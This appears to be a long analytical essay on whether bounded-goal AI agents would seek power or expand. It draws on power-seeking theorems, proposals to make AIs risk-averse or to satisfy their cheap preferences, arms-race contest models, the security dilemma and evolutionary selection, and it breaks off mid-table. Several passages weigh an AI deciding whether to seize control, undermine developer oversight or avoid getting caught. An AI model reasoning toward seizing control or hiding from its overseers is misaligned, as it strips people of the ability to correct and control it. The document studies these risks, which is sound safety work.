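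A result about most variants of a goal may not apply to the goal a designer chooses, an objection Thorstad made to the earlier theorem. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and that the results are not concerning if the AI shares human interests. The count of variants is a better guide to how much room there is for error. A designer who wants the agent to switch off has to rank being off above every alternative, and each extra alternative adds more ways to get the ranking wrong. But designers don't make mistakes by shuffling the ranking at random, so the count doesn't give the probability of a mistake.

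The theorem has another gap for agents that pay for the resources they use. The charge belongs to outcomes that use resources, but shuffling can move it to the off state, so the count includes goals under which the agent pays for doing nothing. The theorem allows restrictions on the settings, but the shuffled settings must be among those permitted. If every permitted goal attaches the charge to the outcomes that use resources, the theorem may not apply. In any case, it covers only which branch an agent takes, not how many cameras the agent buys once it is there.

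### Making large gambles unattractive

Proposals from 2026 mostly try to make an AI content with a modest but reliable amount, whatever else it wants. The most detailed is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They recommend training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Their example uses the function

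u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. A wealth of $100 gives a utility of about 0.63, $394 gives about 0.98, and no fortune gives more than 1.

Suppose this AI thinks an attempt to seize control of everything would succeed with probability 0.5 and otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks people will pay it as promised with probability 0.51 if it cooperates. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98 percent of what it could seize. The risk-averse AI accepts about $394, which has a utility of 0.9806 to it, because 0.51 × 0.9806 is slightly more than 0.5. If it discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that equals a wage of about ten cents a day.

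No payment would be enough if the AI thought it was more likely to succeed in seizing control than to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this. They hope to make deals with AIs that are less sure of success, and to have those AIs help make the stronger ones safe.

The function's shape, known as constant absolute risk aversion, makes the AI accept or refuse the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. Thornley and MacAskill say that such AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer, and they doubt that training could remove this preference altogether. Such an AI would avoid risky investments, which would slow its growth, but it would take any gain that was safe and free.

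A risk-averse agent might also take small forbidden gains. If its risk aversion were much stronger, it would rather steal $10 with 99 percent confidence than wait for a 51 percent chance of $394.

A penalty on effort would change this. With the same function, an AI that lost one millionth in utility for each dollar it gathered would stop at about $921. But Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to work as hard for an extra dollar when it is rich as when it is poor. People work less hard as they get richer because effort is a burden to them, and the proposal is to train AIs whose preferences aren't sensitive to effort. This would make the AIs more useful, but it would also remove what would have made them stop.

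Certainty becomes a problem again with losses, because the function limits how good things can get but not how bad. In one example, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certainty of blue paperclips, however many, to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An agent this worried about disaster might seem to have strong reason to seek control.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing one. Suppose there is a 20 percent risk of disaster. Successful control would prevent the disaster, and payment would soften it. With the earlier probabilities, trying for control leaves a 10 percent chance of the full disaster and cooperating leaves 9.8 percent, so the AI cooperates. The reply works only if the AI expects that it could spend its wages usefully during the disaster. They still advise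 against giving a risk-averse AI the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare, because it might disobey instructions over tiny risks.

The first experiments suggest that training can instill some of this. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave like copies of themselves that had been prompted with a description of a risk-averse character. One test question gave the model an imaginary $70,000 and two gambles, either of which could lose it all. The model was meant to choose an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 over a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000.

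When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions gave the intended answer 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original question format. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test for the right degree of caution. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This was a side effect, though impatience can itself hold back expansion. Choices between imaginary sums are also weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a real chance to gain control of a great deal.

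Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026) proposes satisfying some of an AI's unintended wants instead of changing how it values resources. Developers would find out which of these wants take little to satisfy, and satisfy them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. If an AI wanted a high score on each task, for example, they could give it one. Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal to eat if there were no other way, but hunger does little harm where people can get food honestly.

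Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 small rewards, including a $50 charitable donation, it mostly denied having preferences of its own.

The plan can also backfire if the AI has other wants that are hard to satisfy. Mallen considers an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Fully satisfying the easy ones would leave it with little to pursue except its ambitions, although it would still want to avoid getting caught, because getting caught would mean losing what it had been given.

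## How rivals can make a bounded agent expand

An agent with a bounded goal and a small penalty on every extra unit of resources stops growing if nothing threatens what it has. Adding a rival can change this even if the agents and their goals stay the same. The agent now has to spend resources on security, and the amount worth spending depends on how much the rival spends.

### The contest model

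Economists study this kind of rivalry with models in which each side's effort counteracts the other's. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict by this feature. Two bakers who each work an extra hour produce more bread, but if two litigants each hire an extra lawyer, neither may be more likely to win.

Suppose an agent spends x units of resources on defense and its rival spends y units on attack. In the simplest version of the model, the agent keeps its holdings with probability x/(x + y). If it values those holdings at V and each unit costs it c, its expected payoff is

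V × x/(x + y) − c × x

The agent pays for its defenses whether or not they work. One more unit raises its chance of keeping the holdings by about y/(x + y)², so it should keep adding units until that gain, multiplied by V, has fallen to the cost of a unit:

V × y/(x + y)² = c

Solving for x gives the agent's best reply, which is the amount that serves it best given what the rival spends:

x = √(Vy/c) − y

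With V = 100 and c = 1, the best replies look like this.

| Rival spends | Agent's best reply | Chance of keeping its holdings | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Suppose the rival is an identical agent with as much at stake. If the rival starts by spending 1, the agent replies with 9, the rival goes to 21, and the agent goes to 24.8. Within another step or two both are spending 25, and neither can do better by changing only its own amount. Each has an even chance, the same as if both had spent 1. A lone agent would have spent almost nothing and kept the full 100.

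Spending nothing on weapons is not a stable outcome for two such agents. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) model two sides fighting over a single prize. If one side has no weapons, the other can take the whole prize with near certainty by buying a tiny amount. If the prize is worth 100, sharing it equally without weapons would give each side 50, while arming leaves each with an expected 25. Both would gain from an agreement to disarm, but nobody in the model could enforce one.

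The table also shows that the best reply shrinks once the rival spends more than 25. When the rival's spending reaches V/c, here 100, the first unit of defense would raise the agent's chances by one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, so the agent spends nothing on defense.

A rival that values the holdings enough may choose to spend that much. Suppose it values them at 900. If both sides choose at the same time, the rival spends 81, the agent spends 9, and the rival's expected payoff is 729. If the rival can commit first, it does better by spending 100, because the agent then gives up and the rival is left with 800. A modest agent is therefore easy to drive out when a rival values the same resources much more.

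### Cheap resources

No rival can make the agent in this example spend more than 25, because its best reply peaks there. The general limit is V/4c. A bounded goal therefore limits what the agent spends, since V can't exceed the value of fully satisfying the goal. But the agent can still acquire an enormous amount of resources if they are cheap enough. If units become ten times cheaper, it buys ten times as many.

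With no rival, the agent that wants one car to be red, and values success at 1, only has to protect the paint from accidents and from its own doubts. Its situation is very different if a rival wants the car to be blue just as much.

| Utility cost of a unit | Alone, if each unit halves the chance of failure | Alone, if the chance falls more slowly | Against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 6 | 9 | 250 |
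| One millionth | 16 | 315 | 250,000 |
| One billionth | 26 | 9,999 | 250 million |
| One trillionth | 36 | 316,227 | 250 billion |

When cameras get cheaper, accidents don't become more frequent, but a rival can buy the cheaper equipment too. Each time the price falls, the two agents build a larger stockpile and still have the same even chance of winning. A single car would satisfy either agent's bounded goal, yet at the lowest price they acquire half a trillion units of equipment between them.

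These figures rely on the assumption that doubling one's spending doubles one's odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas allow for weaker effects by raising each side's spending to a power m, usually no greater than 1. In the first example, with V = 100, each agent then spends 25m, or 12.5 when m = 1/2. In 2006 they knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, so the model is better for predicting whether spending rises or falls than for predicting its size.

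With more rivals, each agent would spend less, but total spending would rise. If ten equal agents fight over the same prize of 100, each spends 9. Together they use up 90 percent of the prize's value, compared with 50 percent when there are two agents.

### An advantage for defense

So far a unit of attack has counted for as much as a unit of defense. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a version in which one side has an advantage, φ, between 0 and 1. The defender keeps its holdings with probability

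φx / (φx + (1 − φ)y)

When both sides value the holdings at 100 and a unit costs 1, each spends 100 × φ(1 − φ). That is 25 when φ is 0.5, 9 when φ is 0.9, and about 1 when φ is 0.99. An attacker facing strong walls gains little from each extra weapon, so it buys fewer, and the defender can then spend less too.

A large advantage for attack also lowers spending. At φ = 0.1 each side again spends 9, but the defender loses nine times out of ten. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a fuller model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a few arms are enough to deter it. They do worst at an intermediate balance, and their welfare partly recovers as the advantage shifts further toward attack.

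It also matters whether the means of defense can be used for attack. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, treat weapons and fortifications as separate purchases and find that an economy can settle into a state where nobody buys weapons and all property is secure. A bounded agent in such a world might build walls once and have no reason to add to them.

Institutions can provide a similar advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya apply the model to lawsuits, where the parties spend money on evidence and argument. If the court is good at recognizing the truth, the rightful owner's evidence counts for more. If it counts for nine times as much and 100 is at stake, each side spends 9 on lawyers, instead of the 25 it would spend if both sides' evidence counted equally. But if the judge starts out nine to one against the rightful owner, the advantage is canceled and each side spends 25 again.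 An AI agent whose property was protected by a fair court would have less reason to build up weapons or legal resources.

### When defense becomes expansion

An agent can arm itself without expanding. If it has 100 servers, it can assign 25 of them to guard the rest. That leaves 75 to work toward its goal, but the agent still owns 100.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas have a second model that works this way. Two agents with 100 units each divide them between weapons and production, and the winner of the contest takes everything that both produce. With m = 1, each puts 50 units into weapons if they are equally productive. If one is four times as productive as the other, it puts only half as many units into weapons as its rival, because it gives up more output for each unit it diverts from production. The more productive agent therefore wins only a third of the time.

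Defense can even slow growth. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models a family that loses property to predators over several generations. Early generations tolerate the losses. Eventually the family's property becomes so insecure that it is worth spending resources to deter the predators, and the generations that do this accumulate productive capital more slowly than the earlier ones did.

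Arming turns into expansion when an agent needs more resources to arm itself than it has, or when what would protect it lies outside its borders. A program that runs on ten servers and needs 25 more to defend them has to get the 25 from elsewhere. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives historical examples of the second case. A country that depends on imports may try to control its suppliers so that war can't cut it off. Jervis considers this part of the reason Japan advanced into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. States also try to control land along their borders to keep enemies at a distance.

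New land may then need protection of its own. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years the generals found another territory that Britain supposedly had to hold to keep India safe, and that these places were "getting further and further away from India."

The contest model suggests that this process can approach a limit. Suppose an agent facing an equal rival spends 25 to guard holdings worth 100, and comes to regard its new defenses as holdings too. It now has 125 to protect and would spend 31.25 on it. That brings its holdings to 131.25, but each further increase is smaller, and its spending levels off at about 33. A bounded agent that keeps track of why it wanted each thing may spend even less, because servers it acquired only as guards are worth no more to it than the protection they give.

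Jervis notes that when a great power gives up an outlying position, others may take the retreat as a sign of weakness and attack. A bounded agent might therefore defend places it would otherwise give up, to protect its reputation.

The model also predicts a level of spending rather than endless growth. For growth to continue, something has to keep changing, such as the price of resources. But if a rival simply kept getting bigger, the bounded agent would arm more heavily at first, then cut back once the rival's spending passed 25, and stop arming at 100.

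### The security dilemma

The contest model assumes that the agents will fight and one of them will lose, but two agents with bounded goals may have nothing to fight over. If each wants to count the sand on a different beach, neither has any use for the other's beach.

Agents with bounded goals might still arm against each other. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. Groups that cannot be sure of each other gather power to be safe, their neighbors feel less safe and do the same, and the cycle continues. According to Jervis, the dilemma arises because many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbors. Britain, however, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off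 their colonies.

Adding doubt to the contest model shows how much the agents might spend. Suppose an agent thinks its neighbor will attack with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. Its best reply becomes

x = √(pVy/c) − y

In the original example, if two such agents have the same doubts about each other, each spends 25p, where p is the probability it assigns to being attacked. Each spends 2.5 if it sees a 10 percent chance of attack, and nothing if it sees no chance. Mild suspicion therefore leads to only a little arming, unless the arming itself increases the suspicion.

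How much a neighbor's weapons should frighten an agent depends on how often peaceful agents arm. Suppose one agent in ten is a predator, and every predator and half of the peaceful agents arm heavily. Seeing a neighbor arm heavily should then raise an agent's estimate that the neighbor is a predator from 10 percent to about 18 percent, and the agent will spend more on its own weapons. But if every peaceful agent also arms heavily, the neighbor's weapons are no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent. An escalating spiral seems to require agents that treat their own weapons as obviously defensive and fail to see that their neighbors' weapons could be defensive too.

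Vulnerability also matters, because a state that can survive the first blow can wait until another's intentions are clear. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could safely ignore small changes on the Continent. Austria had strong powers on all sides, and if it waited for an aggressor to reveal itself, it might have responded too late. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs, which Britain rejected. A program with secure backups would be in roughly Britain's position, while one that a rival could erase in a minute would be in Austria's.

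The agents also differ in their attitudes to risk. Jervis observes that the more a state values its security above everything else, the more it reacts to slight threats. In the model, such a state has a high ratio of V to c. An agent that cares only about one small task may have a very high ratio, because it values no other use of its resources.

### Whether the dilemma needs a predator

International relations scholars disagree about whether states that want only to be secure would behave like this. John Mearsheimer thinks they would. His theory, offensive realism, starts from five assumptions about great powers: no authority stands above them, each can do the others some harm, none can be certain of another's intentions, all of them want to survive, and they act rationally. From these assumptions, which don't include a desire for conquest, he concludes that a great power is safest when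 it is much stronger than everyone else, and that great powers will therefore take power from their rivals whenever they expect to lose little enough by trying.

Randall Schweller objected to this style of argument in 1996. If every state wants only to keep what it has, he argued, no state is in danger and there is nothing to arm against. Theories that trace conflict to the search for security therefore tacitly assume a predatory state. The contest model partly supports him, because when both agents are certain that neither will attack, p is zero and so is their spending.

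Certainty is hard to achieve, though. An agent that suspects its neighbor is a predator will arm even if no predator exists. Jervis adds that knowing a neighbor's present intentions isn't enough, because leaders and values change and no government can bind its successors. But I think it is too quick to dismiss Schweller on these grounds.

The spending still depends on the possibility of a predator. If agents with expansionist goals were unheard of, p would be tiny and so would the spending. Defensive expansion can occur when no agent wants to conquer, but only if there is some reason to think that one might.

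Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that peaceful states can often remove doubts about their motives by doing things that would leave a predator worse off. Suppose an agent could publicly scrap half its weapons, and that gaining its neighbor's trust is worth 15 to it. A peaceful agent would lose 5 in security by scrapping them. A predator would lose 30, because it would also give up what it was planning to seize. Only the peaceful agent would do it, so its neighbor can infer that it is peaceful and disarm too. Kydd also thought that democracies reveal their motives by debating policy openly. On this view, states that seek only security should rarely fight each other.

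Montgomery replies in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that such gestures work only in narrow conditions. When defense has a large advantage, every kind of state prefers defensive forces, so having them reveals little about a state's motives. A state then has to make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful. States can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if others can tell offensive forces from defensive ones and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. Montgomery illustrates this with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies.

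An advantage for defense thus makes trust harder to establish, but it also reduces how much agents spend when they distrust each other. With φ at 0.9 and a 10 percent fear of attack, two agents in the contest model would each spend less than 1, so a bounded agent could stay suspicious of its neighbors for a long time without growing much.

### Conflict between agents with unrelated goals

States have histories and grudges, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of simply sharing a world. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tried to isolate it by simulating two agents in a maze of 31 cells. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Each agent's rewards depended on where both agents were. The researchers drew the two sets of rewards at random and independently, so the agents' goals were unrelated.

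The human agent first learned the best way to move for each of its many possible goals, without a trained AI present. The researchers then froze its behavior and let the AI learn the best response. For every pair of positions, they calculated each agent's power, adapting the measure that Turner and colleagues had defined for a lone agent. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the two agents' power to see whether one had less where the other had more. A correlation of −1 would mean that the agents' interests in position were exactly opposed, and 0 that they were unrelated.

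| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals were unrelated. In one comparison, using short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human agent's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more choices.

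Stopping the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost power when they stood next to each other, because each blocked the other's way. Both therefore benefited from keeping apart, which made their interests less opposed. The far-sighted AI, however, had the most power when it could trap the human agent in a dead end at the edge of the maze. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of this option appeared rather abruptly as they made the agents more far-sighted.

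The experiment supports the idea that unrelated goals can lead to conflicting interests, but it provides little evidence about expansion. The maze contains nothing to accumulate, and the researchers measured how much each agent could achieve from a position, not whether it sought power. The human agent also never got to adapt to the AI, so the setup resembles exploitation more than an arms race between equals. Because the rewards depended on both positions, each agent's movements changed the other's prospects even when they could pass through each other. Two agents counting sand on separate beaches would not affect each other this way.

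Stavrianos, in a project that Alex Turner supervised, proved a more general result about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's power here is the best reward it could get if everyone else kept playing as they do now, averaged over the goals it might have. The result is that the players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only when every player is already making its best reply.

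In chess, for example, if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the total is 0. Two beginners may both play so badly that either could win by switching to perfect play while the other carried on as before. Each then has a power of 1, and their powers add up to 2. When each is playing the best reply to the other, neither has any mistakes left to exploit, and their powers add up to 0. The proof uses the same reasoning. A player's power is the best reward it could get, which is never less than the reward it actually gets. Since the actual rewards add up to the fixed total, the powers must add up to at least that much.

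Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable, so one agent's gain is increasingly another's loss. That would help explain why capable agents might fight over resources that less capable ones leave alone. Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's post, saying that it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how AI training works. This criticism doesn't affect the theorem, which is about players with given rewards, but applying the theorem to trained systems takes more care.

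The theorem's main limitation for bounded agents is that it assumes a fixed total, so one player can gain only if others lose. Agents whose goals need few resources can often all succeed at once. The contest between two armed agents doesn't have a fixed total either, because both can keep more by spending less on arms. Bounded agents come closest to the theorem's conditions when they want the same scarce thing, like the two agents that want one car to be different colors.

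## What evolutionary game theory says about expansionist types

In the contest model, agents arm because rivals give them a reason to. Selection can also make a population expansionist without any member changing its goals. Suppose half the cafés in a city belong to owners who never want a second branch, and half to owners who open another whenever they can afford to. Twenty years later, the second group may run nearly all the cafés, although no owner's ambitions have changed.

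Evolutionary game theory studies how such populations change. It gives each type a fitness, the rate at which it survives, grows or gets copied in a given environment. Other agents are part of that environment, so a type's fitness can depend on how common it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives an early example from the biologist Ronald Fisher. When a population has more females than males, the average male leaves more grandchildren than the average female, so a tendency to produce sons spreads until the numbers are equal and the advantage disappears.

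### How shares change

The basic model of selection is called replicator dynamics. A type's share of the population rises when its fitness is above the population's average and falls when it is below:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is the type's share of the population, dx/dt is that share's rate of change, f is the type's fitness, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. In this equation a share of zero stays at zero, so something else, such as a mutation or a new design, has to supply the first expansionist.

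The shares can be shares of resources instead of agents. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), a paper on which goals survive selection, points out that the same mathematics works if successful types gain influence by taking part in more of the economy's transactions, instead of growing in number.

Suppose agents that don't grow hold 99 units of some resource, and an agent that grows by 5 percent a period holds 1 unit.

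| Period | Growing type holds | Others hold | Growing type's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 47 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 94 | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 141 | 972 | 99 | 91% |
| 188 | 9,629 | 99 | 99% |

The growing type reaches half the total after about 94 periods. Its share rises slowly at first, from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent in the first period, because there is so little of it to grow. Around the halfway point it gains about 1.25 percentage points a period. Someone who watched only the shares might think the type had become more aggressive, although its growth rate never changed.

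### When a smaller share means smaller holdings

By the end of the table, the others have lost nearly all of their share of the total, but they still hold all 99 of their units. If 99 units are enough for what they want, and nobody can take them, the expansionist's growth has not harmed them.

The replicator equation describes shares of a total, so it gives the same result whether the total grows or stays fixed. If the total were fixed at 100 units and the shares followed the same path, the non-expansionist types would fall to about 50 units after 94 periods and to 1 unit after 188. With a fixed total, every gain has to come out of someone else's holdings.

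Force can have the same effect even if the total is growing. Suppose each side commits a tenth of its holdings to a fight over the others' 99 units, and the others keep them with a probability equal to their share of the fighting resources, as in the simplest contest model. At the start, the others commit 9.9 units against 0.1, which gives them a 99 percent chance of keeping their holdings. The chance falls to about 50 percent after 94 periods and about 1 percent after 188, even though they still commit 9.9 units, because their share of the fighting resources has shrunk.

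Markets and votes can also harm agents whose share of total wealth falls. An agent may own its servers securely but still have to buy electricity for them. If the electricity supply is fixed and everyone bids in proportion to their wealth, agents with a shrinking share of the wealth get less electricity, until most of their servers stand idle. If votes are allocated by wealth, a growing type could eventually rewrite the rules that protected everyone else's property.

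When agents depend on something scarce that goes to whoever has relatively more, an agent whose share shrinks also loses some of what it holds. An agent with a bounded goal has reason to worry about selection only to the extent that it depends on scarce things distributed this way.

### Imperfect copying

Selection needs the favored trait to last. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived, separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes between one generation and the next:

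change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + average of (w × Δz)/w̄

In this equation, z is an agent's score on some trait, w is its fitness (the number of copies it leaves), and w̄ is average fitness. Δz is the score of an agent's copies minus its own score. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, half are expansionist. Expansionists score 1 and the others score 0, so the average score is the expansionist share, 0.5. Expansionists leave an average of 1.2 copies each and the others leave 0.8, so average fitness is 1. The covariance is the average of fitness times score (w × z) minus the product of their averages, or 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If every copy is faithful, the second term is zero and the expansionist share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting the copies directly gives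 the same answer, since the 50 expansionists leave 60 copies and the other 50 agents leave 40.

Now suppose one in six copies of an expansionist lacks the trait. Ten of the 60 copies are then modest, and the next generation is again half expansionist and half modest. The second term of the equation is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−1/6) = −0.1, which cancels the first term.

With these numbers, the leak also stops expansionists from ever taking over. If they started at 90 percent of the population, their share would fall to about 78 percent in one generation. If they started at 10 percent, it would rise to about 12 percent. In both cases it would keep moving toward one half. If a third of the copies lost the trait, each expansionist would leave only 0.8 expansionist copies, the same as the number of modest copies each modest agent leaves, and expansionists would gradually disappear. Anyone who controls the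 copying, such as an animal breeder or a company that retrains its software between versions, can therefore cancel a large fitness advantage by correcting a minority of the copies.

Expansionism can covary positively with fitness without causing it. For example, expansionist programs might leave more copies because they happen to run on cheaper machines. The trait would then spread as fast as if it did cause fitness, but only until modest programs got the cheap machines too.

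### Hawks and doves

So far each type has had a fixed fitness. But when agents fight over resources, a type that does well while it is rare may do badly once it is common. The hawk-dove game is the standard example.

Two agents want the same prize, worth 20. A hawk fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or to suffer an injury worth −50, so each gets (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average.

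| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −15 | 20 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 10 |

A hawk gets 20 from meeting a dove and −15 from meeting another hawk, while a dove gets 10 from meeting another dove and 0 from meeting a hawk. If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk gets 20 − 35p on average and a dove gets 10 − 10p. These are equal when p is 0.4, so hawks do better and spread when they are less than 40 percent of the population, and doves do when hawks are more than that.

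In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. In a contest where neither always fighting nor always giving way is stable, a population could be stable if, for example, each agent fought 40 percent of the time. Selection can thus favor agents that are sometimes aggressive, as well as a mixture of aggressive and peaceful types.

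In the stable mixture, every agent gets 6 on average, compared with the 10 each would get if all were doves. Selection has made the population more violent and its members worse off, but most of them are still doves.

The share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, up to a maximum of 1. If the prize were worth 20 and the harm were 25, the share would be 80 percent. If the harm were 20 or less, hawks would take over completely, because fighting another hawk would be no worse than giving way. If it were 10, each hawk would get 5 on average, whereas doves sharing the prize would each have got 10. Anything that makes defeat less harmful, such as a backup from which a beaten program can restart, therefore pushes the population toward universal aggression.

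Hawks aren't necessarily expansionists, though. The prize in this game already exists, and the model leaves out what the winner does with it. An agent that fights hard may only be defending the little it has, and an agent can expand without a fight if the territory is empty.

### Frontiers and crowds

Selection favors different kinds of agent in empty territory than in full territory. Suppose a fast type triples every generation when food is plentiful, while a thrifty type only doubles. After five generations in empty territory, a single fast agent has become 243 and a single thrifty agent has become 32. But suppose a fast agent needs two units of food to replace itself and a thrifty one needs only one. Once crowding cuts the supply to between one and two units per agent, the fast type declines while the thrifty type keeps increasing.

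Biologists call selection for rapid growth in uncrowded conditions *r*-selection, and selection for doing well in crowded ones *K*-selection. Spatial sorting also occurs at the edge of a spreading population. The individuals that traveled farthest end up together at the front and mate with each other, and their offspring start from there. Traits that help an organism travel can therefore build up at the front even if they don't help it reproduce.

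Several laboratory experiments have tested whether this makes populations spread faster. Their design resembles the test of freezing a population. All the populations reproduce and spread, but in some of them the experimenters keep the mix of types at the front from changing. Any difference between these populations and the others must come from evolution.

Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, compared the spread of evolving and non-evolving populations of thale cress, a small weed. They sowed equal numbers of 14 genetic types in the first pot of each row and let the plants spread from pot to pot for six generations. They kept some populations from evolving by replacing each generation's seedlings with random draws from the original seeds. Where the pots stood next to each other, the evolving populations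 spread 11 percent farther, a difference that was only marginally significant. Where the gaps between pots were 12 times the average distance a seed travels, the evolving populations spread three times as far as the non-evolving ones.

The large difference across wide gaps seems to come partly from competition. Few seeds travel that far, so a population usually has to fill a pot before one of its seeds reaches the next. The plants at the front are then crowded, and those that produce more seeds under crowding send more across. Competitive ability had evolved about equally in every kind of row, but it affected spread more where there were gaps. Plants at the front were also taller in the rows with wider gaps. The fast type therefore does not always have the advantage at a frontier. If reaching the next empty place takes a large stockpile, agents that do well in crowds may get there first.

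The two beetle experiments used continuous habitat and a different control, in which the experimenters shuffled the beetles' locations every generation without changing how many were in each place. In Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne's *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (2017), flour beetles spread 6 percent faster over eight generations when they could evolve. Descendants of beetles from the front dispersed 92 percent more than those from the core. But their populations grew 9.9 percent more slowly than those of the shuffled beetles' descendants, the opposite of what *r*-selection would produce.

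Weiss-Lehman and colleagues think chance may explain the slower growth. Only a few beetles start each new patch, so any harmful genes they carry can travel with the front, a process biologists call gene surfing.

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, found much the same with bean beetles over ten generations. Evolving populations spread 8.9 percent farther than non-evolving ones but did not differ in reproduction. The variance in speed between populations was 41 times as high among the evolving ones, which included the two slowest populations in the experiment.

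| Experiment | Habitat | Effect of evolution on spread | Traits at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Continuous | 11% farther | More competitive |
| Williams and colleagues | Widest gaps | 200% farther | More competitive, taller |
| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues | Continuous | 6% faster | More dispersal, slower growth |
| Ochocki and Miller | Continuous | 8.9% farther | More dispersal, same reproduction |

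The experiments support spatial sorting better than the idea that fast reproducers evolve at frontiers. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions* (Fronhofer and Altermatt, 2015), populations also evolved to disperse more, but the paper suggests that organisms at the edge became more "prudent" foragers, and population density was higher at the edge than in the core.

In continuous habitat, populations that could not evolve still spread at least 90 percent as far as those that could. Most of the spread came from what the organisms were already disposed to do, and selection added a little. Selection accounted for most of the distance only where the next empty place was hard to reach. These results cover a few generations of weeds and beetles, and an advantage of a few percent can become large if it keeps compounding. Even so, rapid spread alone is not good evidence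 of selection.

### Which goals survive

Plants and hawks in these models follow fixed rules. Agents with goals can work out what to do in each situation, and selection can then act on the goals. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari proposed studying this in two steps. Agents first choose whatever best serves their goals, given what the others choose. The results determine the agents' fitness, and goals that lead to higher fitness become more common.

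If an agent's results depend on nobody else, only the goal of maximizing its own fitness can survive selection, because an agent with any other goal would sometimes give up fitness to pursue it. Heifetz and colleagues show that in almost every game, other goals can survive if agents can see each other's goals. For almost any way of distorting an agent's goals away from fitness, some amount of the distortion, in one direction or the other, makes the agent fitter than having none.

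The argument compares two effects of slightly distorting an agent's goal. First, the agent acts slightly differently from the way that would maximize its fitness. This barely reduces its fitness, just as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. Second, rivals who see what the agent wants change what they do, and the effect of this on the agent's fitness isn't negligible. If that effect is harmful, the opposite distortion helps.

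One of their examples is about agents that overvalue their own output. When an agent produces x and its rival produces y, the agent's fitness is

(a − x − by) × x

With a = 95 and b = 0.5, each unit that the rival produces lowers the value of the agent's own units by 0.5. An accurate agent maximizes this quantity. A biased agent acts as if each of its units were worth a little more than it is. Heifetz and colleagues find that selection leads to a bias of

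b²a / (4 + 2b − b²)

which is 5 with these numbers.

| | Output of first agent | Output of second agent | Fitness of first agent | Fitness of second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 38 | 38 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
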